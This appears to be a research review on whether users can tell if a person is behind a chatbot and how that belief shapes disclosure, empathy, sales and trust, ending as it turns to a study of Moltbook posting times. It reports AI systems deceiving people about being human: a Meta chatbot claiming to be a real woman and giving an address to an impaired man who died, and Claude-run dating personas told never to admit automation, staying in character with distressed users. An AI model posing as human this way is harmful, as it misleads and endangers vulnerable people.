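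The main difficulty with using delay to detect a person is that people interpret it according to who or what they already believe is answering. Efendić and colleagues told participants whether a person or an algorithm had made each prediction, and the same delay counted in favour of a person but against an algorithm. A customer who believes that software is answering will interpret a pause as slow software or careful computation, and may never question whether it is software at all.

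### Typing errors and corrections

Adding typing errors to a chatbot doesn't usually make people rate it as more human. Zhou and Hu (2024) note in *Beyond Words* that most earlier studies found that errors lowered a chatbot's ratings for humanness and social presence. Typing errors ought to be better evidence of a person than pauses, because software rarely makes them unless it is designed to, but people who already believe they are using a chatbot may conclude that it is a bad one.

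Zhou and Hu wanted to know whether a chatbot would do better if it corrected itself in view of the user. They built three versions using GPT-3.5. One typed quickly, one hesitated as it typed, and one hesitated and went back to delete, insert or replace text. Participants discussed their hobbies with each version. Unlike most researchers in this area, Zhou and Hu called the chatbots "partners" and didn't say whether they were people or machines. They also added a fake waiting room, where participants spent 5 to 15 seconds before a partner became available.

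| Version | Human-likeness (out of 5) | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Fast typing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Hesitation | 1.7 | 2 |
| Hesitation and self-correction | 2.9 | 6 |

The experiment was too small to establish any of these differences. Zhou and Hu recruited 20 people but could analyse data from only 11, and the differences were not statistically significant. Each version also generated its own replies, so participants were reacting to more than the typing.

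Their comments show that the same behaviour can suggest either a person or a machine. Some thought the self-correcting version was considering its answers, which made it feel more human. One thought it was trying to imitate human behaviour and found this "creepy". Another took the corrections for the intermediate output of a language model and recommended hiding them.

### Regular timing and repeated answers

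Poe thought the Mechanical Turk's irregular timing gave away the person inside. Experiments with robots suggest that people can detect human timing from very slight differences. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* reviews several in which a robot pointed to or looked at something on a screen. In some trials the robot moved after a fixed delay. In others, the delay was set by an experimenter pressing a key in another room, or by a recording of a person's key presses. Participants had to tell the human-controlled movements from the programmed ones. *Autistic traits and sensitivity to human-like features of robot behavior* (2015) found that people could be sensitive to such a difference without knowing what it was. People with fewer autistic traits were more sensitive to it.

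A fixed delay is easy to improve on, however. In 2022 Francesca Ciardo, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) tested a robot that varied its timing. Two participants in separate rooms each sat beside an iCub humanoid robot and responded to signals on a screen. Either the participant in the other room or a program controlled the robot's button presses. According to IIT's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, participants could use only the timing of the presses to tell which.

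The program was fairly simple. It kept its reaction times within the normal human range but did not reproduce their distribution. Participants recognised the human-controlled robot more often than chance would predict, but when the program was in control, they could not tell whether they were dealing with a person or a machine.

People can judge whether a partner is human by how it reacts to them, as well as by how regular its timing is. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, people interacted with a partner through eye movements alone. When they believed the partner was cooperative, they judged it human if its gaze responded to theirs, whether or not it looked at the same thing. Poe's experiment with the Turk's arm relied on a similar cue.

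Consistency in what a system says is the least tested of these cues. Many experiments have varied reply delays, but hardly anyone seems to have varied whether a chatbot gives the same answer twice or keeps to one persona, and then asked users if a person was involved. The robot experiments come closest. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* showed people an iCub that either copied the varied head and eye movements of a real person or kept repeating a single pattern. Pupil dilation predicted individual differences in sensitivity to hints of human-likeness in the robot's behaviour.

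Some of Zhou and Hu's participants treated repetition as a sign of a machine. One complained that the hesitating version "repeats the same answer several times" and didn't act like a human. Another said it had repeated their own words back to them, which people don't do. But the repetition was an accident, probably because Zhou and Hu had limited the length of replies and kept resetting the model, which made it lose track of the conversation. Nobody compared these participants with others who had the same conversation without the repetition.

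Repetition is probably weak evidence that no human is involved, because support workers who send stored replies also repeat themselves, and language models can word the same answer differently each time.

### People posing as chatbots

Wizard-of-Oz studies test directly whether users notice a hidden person. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), the travel bot was actually one of five customer-support workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork for $10 to $20 an hour. The researchers were studying how descriptions affect people's opinion of a bot, so they told most participants that it was modelled on a character such as a toddler or a "shrewd travel executive". Participants then asked it for help choosing flights and a hotel.

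The workers had instructions to be emotionally neutral, used template replies for many common exchanges, and said they didn't have the information when a question went beyond their database. These rules made them more like a bot, but many real support workers follow similar rules.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how they thought the system worked technically. Two coders read the answers and agreed that 13 people suspected a human. In most of these cases, the worker had made a typing error or taken too long to reply. One participant was "like 90% sure it's not a bot". Others confidently described software that didn't exist. A programmer, for example, said that the bot parsed the user's words and checked them against a database.

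In one study, Khadpe and colleagues excluded 13 of 153 participants, or about 8.5%, for being suspicious, which left 140. They report the rate as 10.4%, which would be correct for 125 participants, the minimum they had planned for. In a second study with 120 people, five were suspicious, or about 4%.

These rates show that trained operators can stand in for a bot for about 15 minutes without most users suggesting that a person was involved, but not that users would be unable to find out if they tried. The researchers had told all participants that they were using a bot, and a question about technology gave them no reason to mention a person. Some may have had unspoken doubts. Participants also had a travel task to finish and nothing to gain by testing whether the bot was real.

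The study had no comparison group using a real bot, so it can't show how often people suspect a hidden person when there isn't one. Without that figure, we can't calculate how strongly a user's suspicion indicates a hidden person, but we can put a limit on how reassuring a lack of suspicion should be.

A user who notices nothing odd in a conversation has almost no grounds for concluding that nobody is behind the system. In the first study, 91.5% of users did not suspect the hidden operator. Suppose that users of real bots never suspect a person. The likelihood ratio is then 0.915, so someone who began by thinking that a hidden operator was 50% likely, and then noticed nothing odd, should still think it 48% likely. If a few users of real bots are suspicious too, noticing nothing is even weaker evidence.

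### A robot with a person at the controls

People do little better when they know they should be looking for a person. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, told 34 participants in Barcelona that either a human or an AI would operate a robot called IVO. Participants asked the robot for information about a university building and decided whether to hand it a package. They did each task twice, once with the robot staying in place and once with it approaching them. Half the participants had a human operator throughout, and half had GPT-4o-mini.

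The robot had the same voice and movements whether a human or an AI wrote its replies. Human operators typed their replies, which the robot then spoke. The researchers delayed the AI's replies to imitate typing, using a formula similar to Jones and Bergen's, and prompted the AI to behave like the human operators in a pilot study.

Participants gave a verdict after each of their four interactions, and 71 of the 136 verdicts were correct (52%).

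| | Human operator | AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Participant said "AI" | 50 | 53 |
| Participant said "human" | 18 | 15 |
| Participant chose "response too slow" as a reason | 37 | 53 |

Participants answered "AI" 74% of the time when a person operated the robot and 78% of the time when an AI did. The likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict is about 0.94, so the verdict gave almost no evidence that no person was operating the robot. Live judges did better than this in all of the text-based Turing tests. The ratio is imprecise because each participant judged the same operator four times, so the 136 verdicts are not independent.

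Participants complained that replies were too slow in 70 "AI" verdicts and only 20 "human" ones. Hriscu and colleagues describe slowness as strongly linked to the perception of AI, but the counts differ mostly because participants said "AI" much more often. The complaint was nearly as common in "human" verdicts (61%) as in "AI" verdicts (68%).

Participants chose slow replies as a reason in 54% of interactions with a person and 78% of those with the AI, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. A reply that seemed slow was therefore weak evidence against a person in this experiment, whereas the suspicious participants in Khadpe and colleagues' study assumed that slowness pointed to a person. Hriscu and colleagues had created much of the AI's delay themselves, so we can't infer much about other robots from this ratio.

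The human operators also sounded like machines. The researchers had told them to answer accurately, using only a document about the building, and their answers were more formal than those of the AI, whose prompt asked it to be informal in the package task. Some participants wondered whether someone had deliberately made the operator resemble an AI. Companies that hide workers behind a product have similar reasons to make those workers follow a script, which would make them harder to detect.

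Factual mistakes helped participants identify the operator more than style did. In only eight cases, the AI answered a question about something that wasn't in its document when it should have said that it didn't know. Participants correctly identified the operator in six of them.

### Chatbots that speak through people

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, reversed the usual arrangement by hiding a machine behind a person. They trained people to repeat a chatbot's words as they heard them through an earpiece, and called the combination an "echoborg". The chatbots of the time were much less convincing than today's, but the experiments still help separate judgements of how human-like the words are from judgements of whether a person is choosing them, which other studies tend to mix.

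In a Turing test, 41 judges compared the chatbot Cleverbot with a real person. All 21 who read the replies as text identified the person, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two people speak the replies aloud. Cleverbot still seemed more human with a human voice and body (4.1 out of 10, compared with 2.1 as text).

The result changed when Corti and Gillespie gave participants a reason to expect strange answers. They told 58 people that their partner would either be producing a chatbot's words or be a person imitating a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Of the 28 people who met an echoborg, 22 thought their partner was a person imitating a chatbot, as did 11 of the 30 who read the replies on a screen.

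The group that read text is more relevant to users of online products. It saw no human face that could mislead it, yet 37% concluded that a person was composing the words. In Khadpe and colleagues' first study, a person really was composing them, but only 8.5% suspected it. The tasks and questions were too different for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that suspicion depends heavily on whether somebody has mentioned that a person might be hidden behind the system.

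In the final experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 41 people that they would be chatting with another research participant, and didn't mention chatbots. Of the 21 who read the replies as text, 14 said afterwards that they felt they had been talking to a machine. Only 3 of the 20 who met an echoborg said so, while 15 suspected that the person was acting or using a script.

The two groups nevertheless gave their partners almost the same score for human-likeness, 3.0 out of 10 for text and 2.7 for the echoborg. Both thought the conversation was mechanical, but people who could see a human body looked for a reason why a person would talk so strangely. Ratings of human-likeness, which most experiments on delay rely on, are therefore a poor substitute for asking people whether they think a person is there.

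The text version of this experiment also involved a hidden person. A researcher in another room listened through a concealed microphone, typed what the participant said into the chatbot, sometimes paraphrasing, and sent back its replies. The 14 people who sensed a machine were right that software had chosen the words, but a person had relayed the whole conversation.

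## Experiments on what changes when people believe someone is there

A belief about whether a person is there can change how someone behaves even if the belief is wrong. To measure this, researchers give all participants the same system or messages and vary only what they tell participants about who is behind them. Any reliable difference between the groups must come from the belief. Sundar and Nass used this method to test whether computer users have the programmer in mind.

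The most informative experiments vary both what participants are told about their partner and whether the partner is actually a human or a machine. Two of the four resulting groups therefore believe something false that ordinary users can also believe. A user who wrongly thinks nobody is there may reveal too much, and one who mistakes a machine for a person may expect care or rescue that will not come.

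### Telling secrets to a machine

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) used all four groups to study health interviews. Participants talked to SimSensei, a virtual woman on a screen who asked about symptoms such as poor sleep. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told others that it was like a puppet, controlled by a colleague in the next room who would see and hear them and choose what it said. Whichever they were told, software controlled the interviewer for some participants and a hidden person controlled it for the others.

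The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist and kept 154 after exclusions. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a human operator was, scoring 16.5 on a questionnaire compared with 18.6, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. (The paper gives 0.75, but its means and standard errors imply the smaller figure.) The computer group also tried less hard to make a good impression, scoring 56.3 compared with 59.8.

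Whether a person secretly ran the interviewer had no detectable effect on either score. Participants found the system easier to use when a person was running it, so they noticed some of the difference in quality, but they didn't feel any more watched.

One participant who knew about the supposed operator complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." But Gratch and colleagues had only questionnaires and remarks like this one, not an objective measure of what people revealed. According to USC, where they worked, a journal paper on the research found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

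Judging from the paper's numbers, the researchers removed at least 55 people for giving the wrong answer when asked whether a human or a computer had controlled the interviewer. Answers counted as wrong if they contradicted what the researchers had said, so anyone who was told "computer" but correctly detected the hidden operator would have failed. The results therefore describe people who accepted what they were told, as in most experiments of this kind.

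The story was also about someone watching live. A chatbot user's messages are more likely to be reviewed afterward, and people may not hold back as much when the reader comes later. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people wrote their answers on a separate sheet and sealed it in an envelope so that the interviewer couldn't see it. They answered more honestly, even though they knew somebody would eventually read the sheet. A user who has read in a privacy policy that staff may review chats could confide just as freely for the same reason.

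But people don't always open up more when they believe they are talking to a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany exchanged answers to a series of questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came either from Google's PaLM 2 model or from students who had written them in advance. The study tested the effect of labelling the partner as a human or an AI on 334 of the participants, all of whom discussed emotional topics. Those who thought their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers, which the researchers interpret as lower motivation to take part. People may worry less about what a machine thinks of them but also have less reason to talk to it.

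### Who seems to care

The students who believed in a human partner made the opposite mistake, because even the answers written by humans came from people who were no longer there, and no partner ever read what the participants wrote. In the part of the study where everyone was supposed to have a human partner, the researchers excluded only 6 of 359 people for doubting that the conversation was live. Random pauses of 3 to 10 seconds helped make it seem so. The researchers collected data for more than three months and told participants the truth only two weeks after data collection ended, so some of them went on believing in their partner for months.

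Participants rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. Labeling the partner an AI instead of a human lowered the average rating from 4.17 to 3.72, but participants still felt closer to the supposed AI at the end of the conversation than at the beginning.

In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation from their own lives and received a reply written by a language model. They judged the reply more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written it. The difference came mostly from replies that emphasised caring about the participant and sharing their feelings.

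Rubin and colleagues never told participants that a person had written a reply with AI's help, but some suspected it, and the more they did, the less empathic they found the reply. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the label because the researchers did not assign suspicion at random. Participants could have suspected AI because the reply already seemed cold. If suspicion does lower the ratings, it will also hurt people who write their own messages. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* includes a warning that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume that AI writes all of them.

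*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a course project, repeated the first of the nine studies with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants waited 60 seconds for a reply, whether they thought a human or an AI was writing it. Labeling the reply as human or AI had a slightly larger effect than in the original. Suspicion of AI help made no significant difference, but the sample of 272 was too small to rule out a modest one.

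In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, all participants talked to the same counselling chatbot. Those who thought it was human rated its support at 7.12, compared with 6.34 among those who knew it was a chatbot. The researchers then told the first group that it was a chatbot and asked them to rate the same conversation again. Their ratings fell, including the score for their relationship with the counsellor, which went from 7.53 to 7.00.

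Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found a smaller effect. Their participants read relationship advice addressed to somebody else. In the first experiment, the differences between labels were too small to pass the researchers' strict significance test, and 31% of the original participants failed a question about what they had been told. The researchers then repeated the label on every page, with a picture of a person or a robot, and found small effects on overall quality and on emotional empathy (whether the writer seemed to have been through similar feelings or situations to the person being advised). A label has to be noticeable to have much effect, which matters for any law requiring disclosure that a chatbot is a machine.

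The table gives the advantage of a supposed human over a supposed AI in standard deviations. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

| Study | People | Measure | Advantage of a supposed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | 334 | Closeness | About 0.25 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | 725 | Empathy | 0.34 |
| Zhao | 272 | Empathy | 0.47 |
| *Attitudes towards AI counseling* | 110 | Quality of support | About 0.5 |
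| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | 641 | Quality of advice | About 0.15, not significant |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Quality of advice | 0.26 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | 500 | Emotional empathy | 0.21 |

The effects are largest in studies where people received a reply to something they had said themselves. Participants in Festor and colleagues' study had no problem of their own for anyone to care about, which may be why the label mattered less to them.

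The words usually matter too, and people often prefer the AI's. Festor and colleagues' participants thought the AI's advice was better than the human advice under either label. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared replies from ChatGPT and physicians, and found large, separate effects of who had written a reply and who readers thought had written it. Participants found ChatGPT's replies most empathic when they wrongly believed a physician had written them, and rated these above all the other replies.

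People seem to want more than better wording. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* states its finding in its title, and *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, notes that the preference can persist even when people have to wait for a human. People who wait for a reply they would rate lower presumably value another person's attention, which a machine that passes as human doesn't provide. Empathy ratings can't show how much harm is done when a machine passes as human. For example, they don't show whether people who believe their counsellor is human also expect the counsellor to call for help in an emergency.

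### Sales, games and arguments

The best-known result on purchases is from Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot didn't disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%.

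Customers who knew they were dealing with a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Those who didn't know thought it had a person's knowledge and empathy, and bought more as a result. The seller benefited from this mistaken belief. Whether it harmed the customers depends on whether the product was worth buying, which the purchase rate doesn't measure.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues published *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* in the same year. Their study used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to betray the other. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot, and told about half of them the truth about their partner.

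People cooperated about ten percentage points less often when they thought their partner was a bot. This belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done. The bot was better than people at keeping its partners cooperative, but lost this advantage when players knew it was a bot. The gap in cooperation persisted over fifty rounds, and also when another 190 players were told that people do better if they treat the bot like a human.

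In this game, wrongly believing that their partner was human may have benefited players, since those who cooperated more also tended to earn more. The opposite mistake hurt the partner. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 180 people that their human partner was a bot, and players cooperated less with supposed bots whether or not they were real people. A customer who is rude to a chatbot could likewise be mistreating a hidden worker.

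A more recent experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), measured persuasion with a current type of chatbot. People debated Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew it was an AI. Others thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this believable. The final sample was 554 people, including a control group who discussed an unrelated topic.

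Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought the AI was a person. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, although the researchers had expected the AI label to work better because people might see a machine as neutral. Mistaking the AI for a person helped participants here, but it would presumably also make them easier to persuade of something untrue.

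The deception was less convincing than in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment. Roughly a third of participants doubted that they were talking to a human, so Ballot and colleagues excluded these 87 people and kept about 180 others. Those who remained may have been unusually trusting, which could have exaggerated the effect of the label. The excluded participants were similar in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers didn't measure gullibility.

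### Whether the effects will last

The sales calls and the cooperation game took place when few people had ever had a long conversation with a machine. If people penalised machines because they were unfamiliar, the penalty should shrink as people get used to them. Luo and colleagues found some support for this, since disclosure had a smaller negative effect among customers who had used AI before.

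The same trend appears in a much larger body of research. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average penalty for AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The penalty was 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, it no longer appeared in measures of what people thought of AI, but it remained in measures of how they felt about it (0.17) and what they did (0.19). However, the analysis includes studies only up to 2023, and only about 5% of the results came from real-world experiments. Many also concerned decision-making algorithms rather than conversational chatbots.

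Newer studies don't show a steady decline in these effects. Zhao's replication in late 2025 found an effect on empathy at least as large as the original's. In a study on health by Ballot and colleagues, the AI label made a chatbot less persuasive. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain this, because all the participants had used chatbots before. The label made no meaningful difference in an earlier, very similar experiment by Boissin and colleagues that wasn't limited to health. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences and bad publicity have since made people warier of AI, and that they are more cautious still about health. Because the two experiments differ in both date and topic, comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

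Familiarity could therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of a label, depending on people's experience of AI. It would be unwise to assume that disclosure still cuts a seller's sales by four-fifths, or that it no longer affects them. There is better evidence that labels affect how much people feel cared for. This effect is usually small to medium, but it has appeared with several models, including recent ones.

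There is weaker evidence that people fear a computer's judgement less than a human's. Gratch and colleagues' participants met a sympathetic interviewer in 2014, when talking to a machine about one's sleep was a novelty. Ballot and colleagues' participants, who were arguing about something they believed, felt that the supposed AI threatened their self-image slightly more than the supposed human did. An argument is very different from a health interview, so both results can be right. But people may no longer see a machine as non-judgemental if it disagrees with them and they have learned to distrust it.

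## What users believe in ordinary use

Outside experiments, users have to work out whether a person is behind a chatbot. They go by the product's name and advertising, what they have heard about AI, and the conversation. No good survey seems to have asked ordinary users separately whether they think a person writes the replies, can step in, or will read the chat later. Most surveys ask about privacy in general. The other evidence comes from interviews, leaks and individual incidents, which can show that some people hold a belief but not how many do.

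### Whether a person is writing

Most people who use a product labelled as AI probably believe the label. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), 1,060 people chatted with a language model that the researchers had introduced as an AI agent. When the researchers asked afterwards what it really was, 956 (90.2%) chose an AI, 81 (7.6%) couldn't tell and 23 (2.2%) chose a human. These people knew they were in a study, which may have made them more suspicious than customers using a support chatbot.

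The result helps estimate how often people suspect a person when there isn't one, which Khadpe and colleagues' travel-bot experiment couldn't show. In that experiment, 8.5% of participants suspected the hidden worker. If the rate without a person is 2.2%, suspicion is about four times as likely when a person is there, which would make it fairly good evidence of one. But if people who couldn't tell also count as suspicious, the rate is 9.8%, and suspicion is no evidence of a person. The questions also differed, since Khadpe and colleagues waited for participants to bring up the idea of a person, while participants in *A Cracked Mirror* chose from a list that included one.

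There seems to be no comparable figure for companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner.

### How users think the system works

Interviews can show where such beliefs come from. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice bot interview 15 students about their use of AI tools, then asked the students about the experience. The students knew in advance that the interviewer was an AI. The bot ran on an OpenAI speech model, which followed an outline the researchers wrote but made up its own follow-up questions.

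One student assumed that the bot would stick to a script, and therefore thought such bots suited tasks with "no deviation". The student was right that people had prepared some of the interview, but the bot generated most of its turns during the conversation, and nobody could redirect it once it had started. Another student assumed that the system monitored everything that passed through it, and a third that AI would be less biased than a person. Zhang and colleagues call these "folk theories" because the students judged the bot by beliefs about how it worked that did not come from anything they had seen in the session.

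Five of the 15 students said it was easier to open up to the bot because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. One described the exchange as "more anonymous". Yet a researcher was on the video call and took notes, the students had agreed to a recording, and two researchers later classified everything the bot said. The students still knew that people were involved, but looking at the bot's interface instead of a face may have been enough to make them feel unobserved. If so, users who confide in a chatbot may still believe that someone will read what they write.

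Long pauses left participants unsure whether the bot was still active. As in the experiments on delay, people who already believed they were dealing with software attributed silences to the software. Another student said, "it's either you're speaking to a bot, or you're not". That view leaves out products in which a person and a machine share the work.

### Who users think will read their chats

Many users doubt that their chats are private, but this doesn't mean they expect a person to read them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 ChatGPT users disagreed, on average, with the statement "My chats with bots like ChatGPT will stay private". They might have been thinking of hackers, advertisers or courts, not of an employee reading the conversation. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about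 half of the participants wanted clearer information about who could access their conversations. One also wanted independent checks that companies delete chats when they promise to.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 US adults in June 2026 whether they knew six facts about AI chats, including "Human employees can review your chats". DuckDuckGo didn't publish a separate figure for that fact, but 43% of respondents knew none of the six, so at most 57% knew about human review. Among people who described themselves as active AI users, about a third knew none, so at most roughly two-thirds knew about human review.

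The true shares could be much lower. Only 25% of respondents knew that courts or police can demand AI chats, and some people may claim to know a fact when it merely doesn't surprise them. DuckDuckGo also has a commercial interest in the results. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* notes that the company ends its report by promoting its private chat service and describes some of its results inconsistently.

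Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* reports a lower figure, with 39.9% of AI users suspecting that companies may "save or review" conversations. Because this wording combines saving with reviewing, a user could agree with it while expecting a company to store chats but not show them to anyone.

### Who does read them

In September 2026, Joseph Cox reported for 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. According to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a contractor reads what a user wrote, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible replies from ChatGPT. Contractors sometimes see whole conversations. They review conversations after the fact, and part of their work is to train the chatbot not to present itself as human.

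The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI filters the text to remove personal information, though it admits that sensitive details can get through. Some tasks also include a summary of the user's "memories", the information ChatGPT has kept from earlier chats, which can indicate where in the world the user lives.

Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is one insider's guess, but Cox also saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. These users seem to have thought the chatbot controlled who saw it.

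Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies, help pages and interfaces of five chatbots as of 23 February 2026 and found that all five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations.

| Chatbot | Where the company mentions human review | How long it keeps reviewed chats |
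|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Mainly in policies and help pages | No separate period clearly stated |
| Gemini | In a bold warning in its Privacy Hub, and in its policy | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat |
| Claude | Mainly in help and privacy pages | Up to two years for flagged content, five for feedback |
| Grok | In help pages and its policy | No separate period stated |
| DeepSeek | In its policy | No period clearly specified |

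Gemini's warning not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see" is the plainest. It is on a Google support page that many users will presumably never open, although Christakis treats it as a warning in the interface.

Users who have told a company not to train on their chats may think this also keeps people from reading them. Christakis found that companies usually still reserve the right to review chats for safety and to prevent abuse. With at least two of the chatbots, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can override the opt-out for the entire conversation.

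Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak from a chat. Each called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions. DeepSeek's chatbot suggested assuming that others could read anything the user typed. Christakis cautions that chatbots can be wrong about their own companies' practices.

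Companies rarely specify which chats people will read, so users can't work out the chance that someone will read theirs. As an invented example, suppose 500 contractors each read 50 ChatGPT conversations a day, five days a week. They would read 125,000 a week, or one for every 7,200 of ChatGPT's 900 million users. If each chat came from a different user chosen at random, a given user would have about a 1 in 140 chance of having a chat read over a year. With numbers like these, a user who assumes that nobody will read a particular chat will nearly always be right, even though people are allowed to read it.

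Companies choose chats for safety review based on their content. OpenAI reviews conversations when it detects that a user is planning to hurt other people, and Anthropic's automated classifiers can pass a conversation to a person. Someone who types something alarming is therefore much more likely than the average user to have a person read their chat.

### Mistakes in both directions

Believing that a chatbot is a person can have serious consequences. Reuters reported in 2025 that a 76-year-old New Jersey man, who was cognitively impaired after a stroke, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that he thought was a real woman. The chatbot had told him it was real and given him an address. He fell on the way and later died of his injuries. One case doesn't show how common this mistake is, and his impairment may have made him unusually vulnerable to it.

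Asking "Are you real?" is a poor test of whether a human is replying. A person will nearly always say yes, and so will a chatbot designed to stay in character, so a "yes" does little to distinguish them. An ordinary assistant will usually admit to being an AI, but a user who has to ask may not know which kind of chatbot it is. An admission of being an AI is much better evidence than a denial, because people seldom claim to be machines except as a joke.

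People who pay for sexual content online may also often mistake a bot for a person. *The Real-Life Replicant Hunter* (Ditto, 2026) is an interview with Tanner O'Donnell, a tester of AI systems who tries in his spare time to expose the bots that some creators use to write to their clients. Most clients don't seem to him to know they are talking to a bot, but he didn't survey them, and his impression is based on the bots he happened to find.

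People also make the opposite mistake. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that callers were accusing human call-centre workers of being AI, though there seem to be no good figures on how often this happens. It could be common, since judges in Jones and Bergen's conversation tests of GPT-4 took about a third of the human witnesses for machines. Workers can't settle the matter by saying that they are human, because a chatbot could say the same.

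### When the person is real but the messages aren't theirs

Users can see a person on a live video call and still be wrong about who has been writing to them, even though a call seems like a much better test than asking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such case. A studio in China used the company's Claude models to help build and run more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but about three in four of the profiles that users swiped through were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user.

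The other profiles belonged to real people the studio had recruited as gig workers, mainly to do what Claude couldn't, such as take live video calls and follow users on social media. The workers also sent messages by tapping one of three replies that a smaller AI model suggested. If a worker didn't tap one in time, Claude apparently replied automatically.

Suppose a user of one of these apps asked for a video call, and the person in the profile appeared and talked to them. The call would raise the chance that the profile belonged to a real person from about 25% to nearly 100%. But the user would still learn very little about who wrote the earlier messages. The person on the screen might have picked some of them from a list and never read others. Huxiu's *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026) makes the same point, that the person on video may be real but not the one who has kept the user company for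 days.

Huxiu also explains why the arrangement makes business sense. One person can keep up only a few relationships by typing. If software does most of the chatting, that person can step in when users want proof that they are talking to a human, and so make many more conversations seem human.

A user could mention an earlier message during the call to see whether the other person remembered it. This would catch a careless worker, but a worker who had just scrolled through the chat would pass.

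Most profiles had no real person to put on a call. The studio instructed the AI personas to deflect requests for calls and photos, and never to admit that they were automated. A refusal was some evidence of a bot, though many real people also don't want to video-call a stranger. When no worker was available, the system could show a pre-recorded "video" instead. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, which could have helped the studio decide whom to reassure.

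Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. These users may have thought another person knew about their situation.

Other operations have combined people and AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a partly automated romance scam in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia.

ChatTJB looks like an ordinary AI chat website but is open about using people to write its answers, and in its advertising "AI" stands for "average individual". *Chattboten vägrar använda AI* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Tucker Bryant, a former Google employee, launched it as an art project in April 2026 and at first answered most of the questions himself. After he advertised it on a billboard in San Francisco, people sent in more than 100,000 questions, at times over 5,000 an hour. Bryant says more than 10,000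 people have signed up to help answer them.

ChatTJB's users take Bryant's word that a person is answering. They would have trouble checking this from the answers alone, since a volunteer could paste a question into ChatGPT and send back the reply.

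## Posting times as evidence of human operators: the Moltbook study

Someone chatting with a bot has only a few replies to judge by. An activity log records when an account did everything it did, often over weeks, so it might reveal a person whom no single message would. Ning Li tried this on Moltbook, a forum that opened on 27 January 2026 for AI agents only. (An agent here is a language model running in software that lets it act unattended, for instance by reading a website and posting on it.)

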